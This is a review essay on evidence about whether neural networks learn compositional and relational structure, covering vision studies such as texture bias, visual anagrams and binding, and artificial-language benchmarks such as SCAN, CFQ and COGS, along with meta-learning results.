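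OpenAI's GPT-5 made the right decision on 98.0 to 100 per cent of the 256 forms, depending on whether the terms were ordinary words or meaningless symbols. When Dong and colleagues also required a correct explanation, the scores fell to between 90.2 and 93.4 per cent. In the condition where every decision was correct, 25 explanations were wrong. Scores on answers can therefore overstate understanding, although a written explanation is not always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer.

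Training can continue after a model reaches 100 per cent accuracy, contrary to their conclusion that optimisation stops there. The usual loss for such models also rewards confidence, so it keeps falling after every answer is right, and developers can train on explanations and counterexamples too. Their remaining point, that no finite set of tests proves a system will be right on every input, is true of any reasoner that people know only through its answers, and it limits what testers can establish rather than what training can produce.

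### From idealised models to real networks

How much a mathematical result implies about real systems depends on the kind of result. A construction applies fully, because the weights exist whether or not any training run finds them. An impossibility theorem applies only where its conditions hold, and the limits on composition show that a small change in those conditions, such as one more layer, can remove the obstacle. A solved model of learning is harder to judge, because it shows that a mechanism can work, but a different mechanism may matter in a network trained on photographs or text.

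Such models are most useful for suggesting measurements. Cagnetta and colleagues propose checking whether language models become insensitive to exchanges of synonyms at the training-set size that the correlations predict. Poggio predicts that most of the weights in certain transformer layers can be deleted with little loss, leaving a number per unit that does not grow with the layer's width. He cites reports of deleting up to 99 per cent in some cases. Heavy pruning would fit his theory but would not by itself confirm it, because a network that had stored many separate facts compactly might tolerate pruning just as well.

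The largest unknown is how common staircases are in natural data. Text and images may contain many of them. People write out the intermediate steps of sums and arguments, and a patch of fur makes "cat" more likely before a network has recognized the whole animal. If so, most of the functions that matter in practice are learnable. But this is an empirical claim, and none of the theorems can establish it.

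Two of the disputed claims also lie largely outside this mathematics. In every learning model above, a person chose the target in advance, so these models don't show whether networks can originate concepts. The learning results mostly concern test cases from the same source as the training data. A network in the Random Hierarchy Model is regularly given new inputs, but nobody has systematically withheld a combination from it. Yang and colleagues come closest to doing so with a classifier trained only on red shapes, but the training of the network beneath it included blue squares. People have had to find out by experiment whether networks can handle combinations left out of their training.

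## From pixels to objects and relations: studies of vision

The idea that networks build objects out of edges comes from research on vision. It is easier to test in vision than in language, because researchers can make images in which an object's parts, texture and arrangement point to different answers. The results have often conflicted, partly because networks differ in their training and partly because many of the tests could be passed using shortcuts.

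### Units that nobody asked for

Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualisation does the reverse. Researchers keep the weights fixed, start from an image of random noise, and change the image step by step to increase the activity $a$ of one chosen unit:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

*Feature Visualization* (2017) applied this method to GoogLeNet, a network that labels photographs. Without further constraints, the method produces a noisy pattern that strongly excites the unit but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Shifting the image slightly at random at each step helps prevent this, and the images then become more complex from layer to layer. A companion post, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes the sequence as edges, textures, patterns, and then parts of objects.

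But a single image can mislead. One unit's image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all of them showed fur. A photograph of a spoon with the right colour and texture also excited the unit. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so it had no good label.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the weights between units and found a car detector that draws on detectors for windows and wheels. Its weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Training produced this part-whole structure without anyone specifying it, but the structure is a template for one familiar object, which is much less than a general rule for combining parts.

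Visualisation depends on a person looking at an image and naming it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had reported that networks trained only to classify scenes develop detectors for objects, and *Network Dissection* (2017) turned this kind of observation into a measurement. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the measurement to a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They marked the places where a unit's activity was in its top 1 per cent and compared them with the places where a separate model detected a given concept:

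$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area where the unit is active and the concept is present}}{\text{area where at least one of these is true}}$$

The 512 units of the last convolutional layer included matches for 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. An overlap of 4 per cent was enough for a match, which is lenient. The unit labelled "airplane" reached only 9 per cent, but a better check supports the label. On photographs from ImageNet, a separate collection, its activity alone distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane".

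Bau and colleagues also switched units off. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting them to zero cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing the top twenty units brought that accuracy close to chance, while accuracy over all scenes barely changed. So the network uses these features as evidence when it classifies a scene.

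The scene labels might have supplied the concepts indirectly, since people had already divided the visual world into hundreds of categories. To check this, Bau and colleagues examined image generators trained on photographs without labels. In one that generated churches, switching off twenty tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on door units could turn a window into a door but did not put a door in the sky. The effect therefore depended on the surroundings, which would not happen if the units only stored a patch of pixels.

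Abstraction builds up less gradually across layers than the standard picture suggests. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2022) measured how images cluster in the layers of a 152-layer classifier. The early layers removed differences irrelevant to the task, until at layer 34 the images formed a single cluster. Separate clusters for animals and objects appeared at layer 97, and clusters for the final classes only around layer 140. The division into animals and objects is abstract in that it drops detail, but it may rest only on surface features such as fur, eyes and outdoor backgrounds.

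### A cat with the skin of an elephant

If detecting fur is enough to identify a dog, a network might score well on photographs without using shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images in which shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to give a cat's outline an elephant's skin, for example. They made 1,280 such images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, choosing only pictures that all four of their networks had already labelled correctly.

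People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on a category. The score ignores answers that match neither cue. With $n_s$ answers that match the shape and $n_t$ that match the texture, it is

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The rates for the networks were 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

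Much of this preference for texture comes from the training data. BagNets are networks that examine only small patches of an image and cannot relate distant ones. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The BagNet's top-five accuracy fell to 10.0 per cent on images repainted this way. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified 81 per cent of the conflict images by shape, up from 22 per cent when trained on the original photographs.

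This result partly supports and partly undercuts the claim that training does not find higher-level structure. Ordinary training had not led the network to rely on shape, but the same architecture could learn to do so. The obstacle is also the opposite of the one in the parity problem, where a partial solution does not improve performance. On ImageNet, a partial solution based on texture performs so well that the network has little left to gain from shape.

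Many later models choose shape far more often. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their very large model came closer to people on this test than any earlier one. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found even higher shares in image generators, which can classify a picture by checking which label accounts for it best. Imagen chose the shape 99 per cent of the time, Stable Diffusion 93 and Parti 92, while individual people range from 92 to 99. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also found that generative training favours shape. However, in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision networks still followed texture, while networks guided by language during training moved towards shape.

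In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question how much the original scores mean. They point out that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives the networks more texture than shape to use. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from normal photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, and 83 per cent when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid it kept only 28 per cent, against 76 for people. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Shuffling small pieces also creates false edges and breaks up larger patterns, so the 28 per cent probably mixes several effects. But the same architecture with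 a modern training recipe kept 62 per cent, and that difference is hard to explain by the method alone.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the ratio because a model that finds the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same score as one that finds them in 80 and 20 per cent. When they let convolutional networks choose among all the labels the networks had learned, on average the networks found the shape in 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent. The networks recognised neither in most images, so the well-known percentages describe only the minority of answers that matched the shape or the texture.

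### The same pieces, rearranged

Sensitivity to how parts are arranged matters most for compositionality, and a network can prefer shape to texture without being very sensitive to arrangement. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this sensitivity directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it labels both pictures correctly, so a model that ignores arrangement cannot do well. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 attempts.

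BagNets scored close to chance. Results varied widely across 86 trained models, even between models that were equally good at labelling photographs. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 23.6 per cent of the pairs right. SigLIP, a model of the same design and size that learned to match images with text, got 77.8 per cent, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower. The best models approached human scores. Training on repainted photographs, which had greatly raised the shape share in the earlier experiment, made little or no difference here.

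Doshi and colleagues also intervened inside DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without labels. The score fell sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers draw information only from its close neighbours, but hardly changed when they allowed only distant patches. The model therefore recognises these objects by relating parts that are far apart, which the critics said networks do not do.

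An anagram pair combines the same parts into different wholes, as do the sentences "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". However, the models had seen wolves and elephants many times, so they could have recognised these familiar arrangements without having a rule for interpreting unfamiliar ones.

### Same or different

A network that learns to recognize matching pairs of squiggles, and can then recognize matching pairs of teapots, has learned a relation, because the two kinds of pairs have nothing else in common. Honeybees and three-month-old infants can learn this relation.

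Convolutional networks at first could not learn the concept of sameness, at least not in a general form. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, tested them on 23 puzzles made of simple line drawings and found that the hard ones were those about sameness. After a further experiment, they concluded that the networks solved such tasks by rote memorisation. Puebla and Bowers (2022), as described in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), found that larger networks did well on new puzzles that resembled the training puzzles but much worse on ones that looked different.

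Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, changed the training before the puzzles by starting with networks that had already learned from photographs. Some had been trained with CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. They then trained each network further on pairs of one type of object and tested it on unfamiliar objects of all four types. The table gives the CLIP vision transformer's median percentage of correct answers over five runs. Chance is 50%.

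| Trained on pairs of | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The bottom two rows show the network using a shortcut. If the training pairs differ in colour or texture, the network learns to compare those, and it fails on images that have neither. Squiggles differ only in shape, so the network has to learn a comparison that also works for the other kinds of image. The best models scored up to 90 per cent on realistic images of three-dimensional objects without training on them.

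Networks that started from random weights stayed at chance on squiggles, as in the older studies. One of these was a convolutional ResNet-50, but the same architecture reached 97.7 per cent after CLIP training. The failures of 2018 therefore came from the training and not from what convolutional networks can represent. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* reports success with a different method, meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

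However, one run in five of the squiggle-trained transformer generalised much less well, so the model learns the relation often but not reliably. "Same" also usually meant identical down to the pixel, which is a narrower notion than two parrots being of the same species. Nor does the result rebut the claim that networks need too much data, because CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images before it was trained on squiggles.

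### Which colour goes with which shape

Suppose a network represents a scene by adding together one vector for each property it detects. A red square beside a blue circle then gives

$$\text{red} + \text{square} + \text{blue} + \text{circle}$$

and a blue square beside a red circle gives exactly the same sum. The representation contains every property but not the pairings. This is the binding problem. Smolensky's tensor products solve it by multiplying each number in the colour vector by each number in the shape vector, which gives every pairing its own pattern. The two scenes then differ by

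$$(\text{red} - \text{blue}) \otimes (\text{square} - \text{circle})$$

which is zero only if the two colours or the two shapes have the same vector.

A model that relies on the additive scheme should easily notice one red object among blue ones, but struggle to find a red square among blue squares and red circles. Its mistakes should be swaps, in which every property it reports is present but in the wrong combination, and they should increase as a scene allows more swaps. People make such mistakes when they see a crowded display very briefly. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*, found much the same pattern in image-text models of that time. As objects were added, the models became less accurate at finding a combination of properties but could still easily find a single distinctive property.

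Captions raise the same problem, because a model that merely adds up words cannot tell who does what to whom. In Winoground, a test by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), each item has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People matched all the images and captions correctly in 85.5 per cent of the 400 items. CLIP did so in 8 per cent, below the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. But Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why is Winoground Hard?* that many of the items also require spotting a tiny detail, reading an unusual image or applying background knowledge, so a model can fail them even if it handles word order correctly.

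Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a much larger test called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. In a typical item, the model sees a picture of a horse eating grass and must choose between the captions "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP answered 59 per cent of the relation items correctly, where guessing gives 50. They attribute this to CLIP's usual training, which hardly ever penalises a model for ignoring word order because the words alone are nearly always enough to pick out the right caption from a random batch. When they added captions with swapped words as wrong answers during training, the score rose to 81 per cent.

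The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a reader can reject some wrong captions without seeing the picture, such as one that says grass is eating a horse. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who introduced the test SugarCrepe, gave earlier tests to language models that received only the captions and scored how plausible or grammatical they were. These models beat the best image-text models. One of the affected tests was CREPE, which uses combinations absent from training, according to *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024). For example, a model that has met crepes and skillets only separately is tested on a crepe on a skillet. Even when a test properly separates training and test combinations, a model can therefore find the right caption by ruling out implausible or ungrammatical ones, without using the image.

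For SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had a language model write wrong captions that sound natural, then balanced the items so that plausibility no longer revealed the right caption. The gains from training on swapped captions shrank considerably, apparently because those models had learned in part what a swapped caption sounds like. This makes CLIP's original failure on ARO look rather worse, since CLIP scored little better than chance even though plausibility could have helped it choose the right caption.

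Measures of image similarity have a related weakness. In *Relational Visual Similarity*, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) note that CLIP and similar models rate images as alike when they share colours, shapes or types of object. The models miss similarities that people see at once, such as the one between two series of pictures that each show something changing over time. Because each score combines all kinds of similarity into one number, a low score does not prove that the model has no representation of the relation.

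### Making combinations that were never in the training data

Image generators allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can train a small one from scratch and know exactly what was in its training data. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used pictures of a single object with one of two shapes, two colours and two sizes, which makes eight combinations. They made a compositional split by training on four of these: a starting combination, such as a large red circle, and the three that differ from it in one attribute. Of the four withheld combinations, three differ from the starting one in two attributes, and the last, a small blue triangle, differs in all three.

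The generator learned to draw all the withheld combinations. It mastered those with two changes first and the one with three changes last, in an order that follows the distance from the training data. The final ability seemed to appear suddenly, but simple arithmetic explains most of the jump. If a picture counts as correct only when shape, colour and size are all correct, then roughly

$$p_{\text{all}} = p_{\text{shape}} \times p_{\text{colour}} \times p_{\text{size}}$$

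When each attribute is right half the time, the whole picture is right about 13 per cent of the time. When each is right 90 per cent of the time, that figure rises to 73 per cent. Steady improvement on individual attributes therefore looks like a sudden jump in accuracy on whole pictures. Combinations involving attributes that were rare in training took many more training steps to learn.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tracked such generators during training. The more an attribute changes the image, the sooner the generator learns it. Early in training, a generator asked for an unseen combination tends to draw a neighbouring one from its training set. Later, its outputs shift quite abruptly towards the correct combination. At that turning point, Park and colleagues could already obtain the correct combination by adjusting the generator's internal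 signals, although the ordinary request still failed. A test that used only ordinary requests would have missed an ability that the network had but that those requests could not yet reliably trigger.

These experiments are probably the clearest evidence in vision that training can find compositional structure. They rule out memorised combinations as an explanation, and nobody built the rule into the network. But the generator does not have to discover that shape, colour and size are the parts, because the request already separates them. It also cannot give a colour to the wrong object, because each picture contains only one.

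### Relations in the models of 2025 and 2026

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, gave current image-text models a test from developmental psychology. The model is given two sample images with a made-up name, "XXX", and must choose which of two other images is also an XXX. For example, both samples might show three objects in the order small, large, small. One option repeats this pattern with new shapes, colours and sizes where possible. The other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. Neither answer is strictly wrong, so the test measures which kind of match the model prefers. Young children tend to choose the matching objects at first and shift towards the matching relation as they get older.

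Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relation in 100 per cent of trials. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini chose it in 32 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43 per cent. When Minegishi and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, these two rose to 83 and 100 per cent, so their low scores without it reflect their default behaviour more than a lack of ability. In the open model family Gemma 4, the share rose from 26 per cent in the smallest version to 100 per cent in the largest. Random variation in colours and sizes lowered the share, especially in smaller models, even though the changes were too small to affect what anyone would call them.

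The perfect scores also need some caution, because a model could get them without registering the pattern of sizes. The objects within the sample all have the same shape, as do the objects within the relational option, while the other option mixes shapes. A model could therefore choose correctly by noticing only that the objects in a picture share a shape, which is a simpler relation. On a harder version about equal numbers, GPT-5.4 chose the relation in 82.5 per cent of trials. The results are good evidence that large models can extend a relation to new objects, but weaker evidence about which relation they extend.

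Video generators are much further from human performance. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) gives them a first frame and an instruction, and uses computer programs to score the resulting video. In one task, a dot has to fetch a key from a maze and then go to the door of the same colour. This is a small binding problem because the key and door must match. On the suite's 100 test tasks, people scored 0.974 out of 1, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.480. The programs give partial credit for each component, so these scores are not the proportion of tasks solved.

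The researchers also trained an open model, Wan2.2, on up to 500,000 examples. Half of the test tasks were new instances of training tasks, and the other half were kinds of tasks not in the training set.

| Wan2.2 | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| After 500,000 examples | 0.760 | 0.610 |

The model improved about four fifths as much on new kinds of task as on familiar ones, which memorising the training tasks cannot explain. But the gains had largely stopped by 300,000 examples, and the researchers take the plateau as a sign that more data will not close the gap with human performance. The experiment cannot show a limit for video models in general, because they kept the architecture fixed and adjusted only a small set of added weights, though their conclusion may be true of this model and these tasks.

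It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects better reasoning. When asked to delete one symbol, Sora 2 deleted it but then rearranged the others, while the trained Wan2.2 left the others unchanged. Leaving the rest of a scene unchanged helps with almost every task in the suite, whether or not the model has grasped the relation being tested. Failures are similarly ambiguous. In the maze, the trained model often moved the dot toward the key and then the door, in the right order, but the dot sometimes flickered or split in two on the way.

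## Tests with artificial languages

A failure on an artificial language is much less ambiguous than one like the video generators' failure in the maze. Researchers who design a language know every word, rule and sentence in it, so they can train a network from random weights on one part of the language and test it on combinations that were certainly not in its training data. The results bear mainly on the claim that training does not find compositional structure, and to a lesser extent on the claim that networks need far more data than people do.

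### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, which pairs simple English commands with sequences of actions. It has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct answer. If $T(x)$ stands for the actions that a command $x$ calls for, two of the rules are

$$T(x \text{ twice}) = T(x)\,T(x), \qquad T(x \text{ after } y) = T(y)\,T(x)$$

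The command "jump twice after walk left" translates to LTURN WALK JUMP JUMP. "Walk left" means turning left and then walking (LTURN WALK), "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "after" puts the second half of the command first. The $x$ and $y$ in these rules are variables of the kind that Marcus thinks networks lack. The rule for "twice" applies to any verb, including a newly learned one.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for machine translation at the time. These networks process a command one word at a time, then output the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations and several ways of dividing the commands between training and test sets.

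| Split | Commands kept for the test | Best network, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth | 99.8 |
| Length | All that need 24 or more actions (training stops at 22) | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" | All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3 |
| "Jump" | All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2 |

A high score on the random split proves little. One network scored about 93 per cent after seeing only 4 per cent of the commands, but nearly every piece of a test command, such as "jump opposite left", also occurred in training, so the network could succeed by joining familiar pieces.

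The length and "jump" splits prevent most of this stitching, but their training data still include examples of every rule the test requires. On the length split, the few successes were mostly on the shortest new sequences. Networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to write the right number of actions, its score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, so many errors had another cause.

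In the "jump" split, the training data included many examples of "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but "jump" appeared only by itself. The trained networks failed on almost every longer command containing "jump". They did much better when "turn left" was the command shown only by itself, because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so they had seen how it fits into longer sequences. The networks' internal vectors for the commands fit this explanation. The vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the one for "look" (1 means the same direction), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

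The "jump" test may be unfair, because the word appears only by itself in the training data and nothing there shows that it belongs to the same class as the other verbs. Lake and Baroni tested this by adding some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. The score was 38.3 per cent with eight of these commands, 77.8 with 16 and 88.4 with 32. A learner that had the rule for "twice" would need only one or two examples to see that "jump" is a verb like the others, and could then interpret the remaining commands at once, whereas the networks improved steadily as more examples were added.

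The networks also made strange errors. One that had nearly mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn said that no native speaker has gaps of this sort.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, argued that SCAN does not always measure the generalisation it was built to test. They reversed the task, so that a network has to recover the command from the actions, and found that models that do well on SCAN do not necessarily do well on the reverse. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, found that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones. But the convolutional networks' errors followed no pattern, so they did not seem to have fully mastered any single rule.

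### How new is a new combination?

In SCAN, a combination is either in the training data or not. Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced this with a matter of degree. Their test, CFQ, asks a network to translate English questions about films and people into database queries. They call the single words and rules *atoms*, and the larger structures built from them *compounds*. A good split should keep the atoms equally common in training and test while making the compounds as different as possible. To measure the difference, let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ in the training data and $q_k$ its share in the test:

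$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{\,1-\alpha}$$

$D$ is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. Suppose the test consists of two compounds in equal numbers, and each makes up 5 per cent of the training data. $D$ would be 0.68 with $\alpha = 0.5$, but is only 0.21 with $\alpha = 0.1$. With the low exponent, $D$ depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training at all than on how often it occurs.

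Networks that answered more than 95 per cent of questions correctly on a random split of CFQ averaged below 20 per cent when this difference was as large as possible. *\*-CFQ* (2020) extended the test to training sets of many sizes. Scores kept improving with more data, but compositional generalisation remained hard at every size.

COGS, by Kim and Linzen (2020), tests whether a network can produce the logical form of English sentences of kinds that were not in its training data. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence but only 16 to 35 per cent on the new kinds. Of the 21 types of generalisation in COGS, 18 are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure but the two were not combined in training. The other three are structural, such as phrases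 nested more deeply than in training. The overall score hides a very large difference between results on the lexical and structural types.

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, went further and separated five abilities with an artificial language of string-editing commands. Two of them are systematicity, as on SCAN's "jump" split, and productivity, as on the length split. The others are less familiar:

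- *Substitutivity* is giving the same answer when a synonym replaces a word.
- *Localism* is working out a whole from the values of its parts, so that replacing an inner expression with its own result changes nothing.
- *Overgeneralisation* is applying a rule to an exception, as children do when they say "goed".

Overgeneralisation is a mistake that suggests a network has done more than memorise its examples. Testing these abilities separately is useful because a network may have some and lack others. For instance, the original transformer scored about 50 per cent on the productivity test but did far better on commands of familiar length.

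### What raised the scores

Within a few years, researchers had found ways to get networks to pass most of these tests. Whether that counts against the critics depends on how much of the compositional structure the networks learned in training and how much the researchers supplied.

A data augmentation method called GECA finds fragments that occur in the same surroundings and swaps one for the other elsewhere to make new training examples. "Walk" and "jump" both occur as complete commands, so GECA can turn "walk twice" into "jump twice", with JUMP JUMP as the answer. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) reports that every GECA run succeeded on the "jump" split. That paper's own method gives the network a separate table for translating single words, and most versions of it reached 99 per cent accuracy at least once. Both methods build in the assumption that the "jump"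 split was meant to test, that one verb can replace another. Their results therefore show that a network can use this assumption, but not that it can discover it.

Changes to the network's settings supplied much less information about the task. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, kept the standard transformer but encoded the distance between words instead of each word's numbered position. They also adjusted the starting scale of the word vectors and continued training after accuracy on familiar sentences had stopped improving. Accuracy rose from 35 to 81 per cent on COGS, and from 50 to 85 per cent on the productivity test in the string-editing language. None of these changes gives the network any information about the grammar. A substantial part of the reported failure therefore came from poor settings, which is a reason for caution about any negative result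 from a single training recipe.

However, the gain on COGS was uneven. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), an ordinary transformer trained for a similarly long time got 93.9 per cent right on the 18 lexical types. A model with that score and zero on the three structural types would average 80.5 per cent across all 21, almost exactly the improved overall figure. Better settings seem to have nearly solved the use of known words in new places but helped little with new structures.

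Step-by-step prompting supplies the structure in the instructions. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Denny Zhou and colleagues (2022) showed a pretrained OpenAI model 14 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and combine their answers. The model then got at least 99 per cent of SCAN right on every split, including length. When prompted to use ordinary written reasoning, it got 16 per cent right. People supplied the method of decomposition, but applying it to thousands of commands outside the examples is a real compositional skill. "Jump" was also hardly a new verb for the model, because its enormous training text included descriptions of jumping and of doing things twice.

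### Practice at learning new words

Lake and Baroni's own remedy, which they call meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network to learn new words. The network trains on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own small language of four words for colours and three for operations. In each episode, it reads up to 14 study examples and a new query, then writes the answer. Because the same words mean something else in the next episode, memorising what "dax" means doesn't help, and the network can lower its loss only by getting better at working out meanings from the study examples. The weights stay fixed after training.

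In the test language, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Fep" triples the colour before it, so "dax fep" gives RED RED RED. "Blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, so "wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN, because "blicket" applies first and "kiki" then puts the result after BLUE.

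Lake and Baroni gave the same test to people, which most work on systematicity had not done. The 25 participants saw 14 study examples, which stayed on the screen, and answered ten new queries. The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Its figures in the table come from sampling its answers according to the probabilities it assigned them.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
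| Answers that follow the rules | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, for outputs longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that translate each word as one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that keep the original word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

When the network gave its most probable answer instead, the best of ten training runs got every query right. A transformer of the same design, trained only on the 14 study examples, got none right in any of ten runs.

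The match between the error rates is weak evidence that the network resembles people. Lake and Baroni measured people first, then trained the network on rule-following answers in 80 per cent of cases and on human-like mistakes in the other 20 per cent. Any network that learned this mixture would be correct about 80 per cent of the time, whatever it had in common with people. A symbolic model with the same mistakes added by hand predicted the human answers equally well. The network had a clearer advantage on a second task, in which people guessed the meanings of made-up phrases without any examples, but for that task it had trained directly on other participants' guesses. The more important result is that a general-purpose network with no built-in symbols learned to use new words correctly from a few examples.

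The method also raised accuracy on some of the older tests, from 0.7 per cent with ordinary training to 99.8 on SCAN's "jump" split, and from 93.9 to 99.1 on COGS's lexical types. But the researchers made the SCAN episodes by shuffling the meanings of the verbs and directions, so in some of them "jump" meant WALK and appeared in long commands. The network could therefore learn from the shuffling that "jump" belongs with the other verbs, which the original split withheld. As with GECA, the researchers supplied the category and the network learned how to use it. The method scored zero on SCAN's length split and on COGS's three structural types.

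### Rules or practised patterns

Lake and Baroni presented these results as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They wrote that the method works when a new episode comes from the same distribution as the training episodes, but does not automatically handle forms of generalisation that the network has not practised. Two groups of critics have since examined how wide a range of generalisation the training covers and how reliable the network is within that range.

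*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) examines the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check progress during training. If we ignore which word has which meaning, 178 of them used a set of three rule patterns that had already occurred together in training. Another 21 combined familiar patterns in a new way, and only one contained an unfamiliar pattern. Overall accuracy was 95.2 per cent, but on the hardest language it was between 37 and 42 per cent for all the models tested, including the three that Lake and Baroni had released.

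This is consistent with Lake and Baroni, who had said that the new episodes would resemble the old ones. But it means that the high score mostly reflects putting new words into familiar patterns, which is a narrow form of systematicity.

Many of the failures critics have reported also lie outside the practised range. No training example had an answer of more than eight colours, and the network writes almost no correct answers longer than that. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, changed the word for "three times" to mean other numbers. The network could learn any number from two to eight, but not one or nine. They then trained new networks without any rule for repeating something four times. These networks could not reliably learn "four times" from examples, even though they had practised with three and five. Lake and Baroni's stated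 limit covers this case too, but a learner who understood repetition as a count would fill such a small gap, so it is hard to see what rule the network could have had.

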